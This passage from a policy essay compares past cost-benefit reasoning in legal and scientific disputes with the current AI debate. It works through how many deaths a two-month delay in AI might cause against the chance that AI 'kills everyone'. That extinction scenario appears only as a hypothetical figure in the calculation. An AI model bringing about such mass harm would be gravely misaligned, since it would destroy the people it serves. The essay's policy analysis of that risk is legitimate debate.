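In the *Pfizer* case, the court treated weighing costs against benefits as part of its job. It noted that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, as Swedish farmers had since 1986. In the benzene case, nobody asked how useful benzene was, and the regulator had to prove that its safety rule would have a benefit. The scientists at Asilomar could only say that they expected recombinant DNA to be very useful, which it turned out to be.

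In the AI dispute, the claimed benefits are large and get little scrutiny. The California report separates risks with established evidence from risks with growing evidence, but its introduction only lists fields, from agriculture to transport, where AI could bring "transformative benefits". Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits that restrictions would prevent.

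Even a rough estimate of the share of deaths AI will prevent would matter, because it would show how much a delay has to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose AI will eventually prevent half of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, and a waiting period postpones this by two months. The delay would lead to about 5 million deaths. On a simple count of people alive today, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If AI will prevent only 1% of deaths, the delay would lead to about 100,000 deaths and would need to lower that chance by just over 0.001 percentage points.
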